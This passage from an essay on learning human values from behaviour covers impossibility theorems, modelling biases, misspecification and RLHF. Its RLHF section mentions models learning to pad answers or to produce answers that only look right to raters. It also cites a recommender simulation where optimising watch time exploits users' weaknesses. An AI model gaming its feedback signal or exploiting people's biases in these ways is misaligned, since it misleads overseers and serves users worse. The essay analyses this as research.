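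The paper doesn't rule this out. Its best counterargument is that the sensible pair must also specify which behaviors are mistakes, and nobody has found a simple way to determine that from the policy. The critic also doubts that simplicity is enough. A good theory of the mind will probably have many parts that don't divide neatly into planner and reward, and people would still have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on. Conjecture 9 seems plausible but unproved. Reading (c), that behavior alone reveals human values, fails even without the conjecture, because Theorem 1 needs no assumption about simplicity, and the reversed pair would still be about as short as the sensible one.

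Asking the woman whether she likes coffee doesn't settle the question, because speech is behavior too, and her policy includes everything she would say if someone asked. The fourth woman, who always does the worst thing by her own standards, would also say that she loves coffee. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists reliable statements of preference among the things that can distinguish two otherwise identical worlds, but it is difficult to know which statements are reliable.

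Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares the problem to interpreting a dishonest politician's speech. Sensible listeners don't take the speech as a source of facts, and they know how to discount it because they already have a good idea of what politicians want. A machine without such an idea could read all of psychology and learn only that psychologists write those kinds of sentences.

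Armstrong doesn't conclude that human values are unknowable, though the essay in Shah's series opens by declaring that "Humans have no values". By 2020 he was complaining that readers took the paper as either irrelevant or a claim that nobody can really know anything. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the machine can then make sense of the rest of what humans have written. In his pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He thinks being swayed by an irrelevant number, for example, is formally very close to having a taste for something. More intelligence wouldn't help in the pessimistic scenario, because the categories aren't well defined.

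### Looking inside Alice

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern what a person does, so they leave open whether someone could learn more from how she decides. Their example is a poker player named Alice, who holds a full house of three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

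A poker player who calls a bet from her opponent, Bob, may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that she will lose. As *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* explains, her call narrows down the combination of belief and preference without narrowing down either alone. Economists face the same problem and sometimes get around it by assuming either the beliefs or the preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves, partly by assuming that they wanted to win.

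Watching Alice for longer would show whether she wants Bob or money only if the observer already assumes a great deal about how people in love behave. Armstrong agrees in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that ordinary observers, who make those assumptions, could settle the question by seeing how she reacts when Bob flirts with her and what she tells her friends. Without the assumptions, an Alice who wants Bob could act in every situation exactly like an Alice who wants money.

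Looking at how an agent makes decisions internally could separate its values from its mistakes. Suppose one version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both call on this hand, but the first seems to be trying to win and the second to lose. Two programs that give the same output in every situation could still work differently inside, and the theorems don't cover evidence about those internal workings.

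The second program computes a number that rises with Bob's confidence, but labeling that number doesn't determine what it represents. It could be Alice's chance of losing, or her chance of winning if she thinks Bob bluffs. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests checking how the number changes with experience. If it moves in the right direction whenever Bob shows his cards, it is probably an estimate of how good his hand is. Researchers would have to do the same for quantities in a human brain, which nobody has labeled.

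Even a complete understanding of an agent's program may not show which of its actions reflect its values. In his essay for Shah's series, Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to press a second button instead. The switch might be forcing the agent to act against its wishes, releasing it from a constraint, or changing what it enjoys, and the program is consistent with all three explanations.

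To choose among them, an observer needs an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake, which observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and agree on many of them, for example that being drunk makes someone less rational. Armstrong often calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because he hopes machines can use the assumptions people already make.

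## Whether the missing assumptions can be supplied

Russell, Christiano and Armstrong agree that a machine can't infer values from behavior without some assumption about how people choose. The open questions are where a good assumption could come from, how accurate it has to be, and whether language models trained on human feedback need one too.

### Writing the biases down

The most direct approach is for researchers to describe people's biases themselves. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. For someone with k = 1 and delays measured in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so she takes $100 now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days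 to $100 in 30, because one more day adds little to such a long wait. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

In their main example, a simulated woman sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and eats there. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Given her route, the researchers' program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error. If she knows which shops are open, either her choices are very random or she prefers the café and gave in to temptation. In another example she eats donuts on two days out of three, and the program still gives a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café. A version that doesn't model temptation infers that she prefers donuts.

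Evans and colleagues used human judgment as the standard of correctness. Volunteers who had seen the woman choose the café on earlier days rated temptation as the best explanation for the donuts. In the two-days-in-three case, the 50 volunteers were almost evenly divided, with 54 percent thinking that she preferred the café (margin of error 7 points).

The researchers made the normative assumption that her impatience was a bias rather than one of her values. Someone who thinks a donut eaten on impulse is as good as any other could keep the same equations and count her impatience, k, among her preferences.

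Researchers can describe other limitations in the same way. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan only a few steps ahead. In one of its puzzles, a player who wants a blue gem uses up a key too early and can no longer reach the gem. The program still infers that the player wanted it, because a short-sighted planner with that goal would make that mistake.

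### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a program that assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong values. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A program that assumed impatience instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and act on that by creating more late-night work.

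In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn from data how a person plans. They assumed that she plans in the same way in similar situations. That still allows the reversed explanation, in which she pursues the opposite of her values as badly as possible, so they also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that her goals in some tasks are already known, which lets the machine use those tasks to learn how she plans.

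They tested both on twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator: a perfect planner, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. The demonstrators moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The researchers measured how much of the available reward an agent would earn by planning with the inferred reward function. They used the same kind of neural network for the planner each time and averaged the results over all twelve demonstrators.

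| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|
| Chooses perfectly | 67.0% |
| Is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Has unknown biases but is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Has unknown biases, but some of the rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Has unknown biases, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. To build in the assumption that people are close to optimal, Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. Without that step, the program learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, yet it predicted behavior better. With perfect demonstrators on new grids, it predicted 72 percent of moves correctly, compared with 64 percent when the step was included. This supports Christiano's point that fitting behavior more closely doesn't show which decisions were good.

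Learning the planner also reduced the reward earned, because the network planned imprecisely. With perfect demonstrators, an exact planner earned 98 percent of the possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need to combine learning with known human biases.

Later work has largely removed that drawback where some rewards are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, using examples with known rewards. It scored close to the maximum on the same test for every kind of demonstrator. In a robot simulation, it learned the goal of moving an object from demonstrators who reached toward the target but never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards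 got 82 percent of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards.

The method also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, provided that the error was regular enough to reverse. It could in principle learn that the woman who always picks the worst drink hates coffee, if its training examples came from people like her and included the right answers. In the simulator, the researchers had those answers because they wrote the rewards themselves. They list estimating rewards from other evidence as an open problem. For a choice of career, somebody would have to judge what people really wanted before training could start, and that judgment is a normative assumption. The method also requires people to behave the same way when the machine is in use as they did in the training examples.

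A narrower problem may require fewer assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Someone who takes one whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20 percent reveals how she weighs getting wet against carrying an umbrella she doesn't need. The paper proves that such decisions can reveal the exact trade-off even if she doesn't choose optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to these decisions, so the proof must still assume some limits on the mistakes she makes.

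### How much a wrong model costs

Any model of human error will be partly wrong, so it matters which flaws are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines a model as robust to a flaw if the inferred reward function still has the same best policies as the true one. By that standard, the assumption that people choose perfectly is not robust to any flaw. Noisy rationality is robust as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often in every situation.

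That condition allows for a lot of random error but not for a persistent bias. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. She takes the worse option most often, so a machine that assumes noisy rationality will infer that she prefers to smoke.

Skalse and Abate also consider a stricter standard, under which the inferred rewards must rank all policies correctly, not just the best ones. A method that assumes noisy rationality meets this standard only if its sole error is in estimating how noisy the person is. Suppose the coffee drinker likes juice more than tea but often forgets the juice at the back of the fridge, so she drinks coffee most often, then tea, then juice. The machine will correctly infer that coffee is her favorite but wrongly infer that she prefers tea to juice, so it will bring her tea when the coffee runs out.

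None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number that makes later rewards count for less. Skalse and Abate find this surprising, since researchers often choose the number somewhat arbitrarily. But their test is all-or-nothing, and they expect a slightly wrong discount factor to give nearly the right policies.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured how wrong inferred rewards become when the assumed model of a person is inaccurate. In the worst case, when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a tiny inaccuracy can cause a large error. For any assumed model and any set of recordings, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. This person behaves oddly at exactly the recorded actions. Hong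 and colleagues consider this case unlikely, because real biases don't depend on which actions are recorded.

Their second result rules such people out. It requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Then

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × D

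Here D is the average difference between the person's real behavior and the assumed model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and c measures how strongly the condition holds. If D halves, so does the limit on the error. But when c is close to zero, the limit is too loose to be much use.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A program had to infer the pad's position from their flying. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot, and as they gradually made it more like the real players, the error in the inferred position shrank.

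This is good evidence that a small flaw in a roughly correct model usually does little harm. But the program only had to find one number, the position of the pad. The analysis also assumes that with the right model of the person, the data would identify her true rewards, so it leaves out the hardest part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. And a good fit doesn't show that a model is roughly correct, because noisy rationality can fit almost any policy, as Rawat and Rust pointed out.

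If an observer models a person's bias correctly, the bias can even make her values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie close to a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so her behavior doesn't show which one she prefers. An overoptimistic person risks the hole for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is overoptimistic can tell which reward is larger.

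### Settling for a guarantee

Another option is to accept that the true rewards are unknown and limit the damage this causes. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose that a machine keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. They also calculate the size of that loss, so people can decide whether to rely on the machine or collect more evidence.

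One kind of evidence that could help is a limit on how badly a person chooses. Without one, always bringing the coffee drinker coffee could leave her worse off by as much as 2. If the machine can assume that she never loses more than 0.5 by her choice, then bringing coffee leaves her at most 0.5 worse off than bringing tea would. The machine can use this limit without a theory of her biases. But the limit itself needs a justification, and although it makes the machine safer, it doesn't help the machine correct her mistakes, because bringing coffee every day only copies what she already does.

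Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine knows the complete policy, but a real observer sees only the situations that arise, which makes all of this harder. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an AI agent's behavior in one environment reveals about its choices in another. The paper generously assumes that the agent chooses optimally according to its own beliefs and that observers can see the quantity it is trying to maximize.

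In one example, a medical AI has correctly learned how two treatments affect a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Doctors want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is fixed by another drug. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has done, but they would lead it to choose opposite treatments for the new patients. In other cases, past behavior can rule out some choices, and observing the agent in several environments helps. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, its past behavior doesn't rule out any choices. A person's choices would presumably be harder to predict, since she may not choose optimally and observers can't see her rewards.

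### Learning from ratings

In a common version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward function r using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is noisy rationality applied to two options. Under noisy rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, so A's probability is exp(r(A)) divided by exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the formula above. Lazzati and Metelli treat comparisons and demonstrations as two kinds of evidence in the same reward-learning problem.

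RLHF therefore has the same weakness as noisy rationality. Random slips average out over many ratings, but a bias that raters share doesn't. Suppose raters are slightly too impressed by length and pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. The formula then gives the longer answer a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the shorter one's. Raters who really valued length would produce the same data.

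Training can also magnify the bias. If the short answer is actually better by 0.3, the long one still gets a learned reward about 0.11 higher, and raters pick it about 53 percent of the time. A model that only maximizes the learned reward will give the long answer every time. Adding raters with the same bias would make the developers more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a similar problem in a system that recommends videos. Whether a user finished a video depended partly on her preferences and partly on her weakness for tricks such as cliffhangers. A system given information about both and designed to get videos watched got about 77 percent of them watched, but left users 2.4 points worse off on the researchers' scale than if they had done something else. A system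 designed to pick the videos users would most enjoy got only 46 percent watched, but left users about 3 points better off. The effect sizes depend on numbers the researchers chose, and watching a video is not the same as rating an answer. Still, the simulation shows how a system can get better at producing the behavior it measures while serving people worse.

Gorman and Armstrong also conclude that a machine that has learned a person's biases in order to correct for them can also exploit those biases, which counts against the first two approaches in this section. They would prefer machines to learn values directly.

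### Why feedback may be easier to interpret

Defenders of RLHF can reply that a rater, unlike the smoker, is trying to communicate. When she picks an answer, she means that it is better. She also only has to recognize a good answer, so her inability to write one doesn't distort the evidence. Schwarzer and colleagues similarly treat behavior as an indication of a person's goals rather than an attempt to achieve them. But their network could interpret gestures only because it was trained on gestures paired with the right rewards. A rater who sincerely prefers a flattering answer communicates her judgment accurately, but that judgment may be mistaken.

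RLHF also has a narrower aim. Developers mostly want useful answers, not a complete account of what raters value, just as the helicopter only had to fly well. This is a good defense when raters can judge the answers well, but it is weaker for long technical answers whose errors raters can't see, because the model then learns to produce answers that look right to them.

Language models may also have a source of normative assumptions that earlier systems lacked. Gorman and Armstrong think listing all the assumptions people make about one another would be prohibitively difficult. But people constantly apply these assumptions when they write. One volunteer in Evans and colleagues' study explained the donuts by saying, "The temptation was too much to fight". Novels, advice columns and letters are full of similar explanations, and language models learn from a great deal of such text.

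This seems the most promising way to supply the missing assumptions, because nobody has to write them down or know the right rewards in advance. Gorman and Armstrong didn't test it on a language model. A fair test would give a model records of imperfect choices, such as the walks to lunch, and compare its inferences with people's. It would also include unfamiliar cases, since a model could repeat a familiar explanation for donuts without being able to recognize a new kind of mistake.

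A good result would still leave two difficulties. First, a language model may be able to identify padding as a fault and still learn to pad its answers, because the formula for comparisons takes the raters' choices at face value. Developers would have to use the model's judgments about human error to correct the ratings, and decide when to trust those judgments over the raters'. Second, people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues' volunteers were almost evenly split over what the woman in the two-days-in-three case preferred, so a model that had learned their judgments perfectly would be just as uncertain about her preference.
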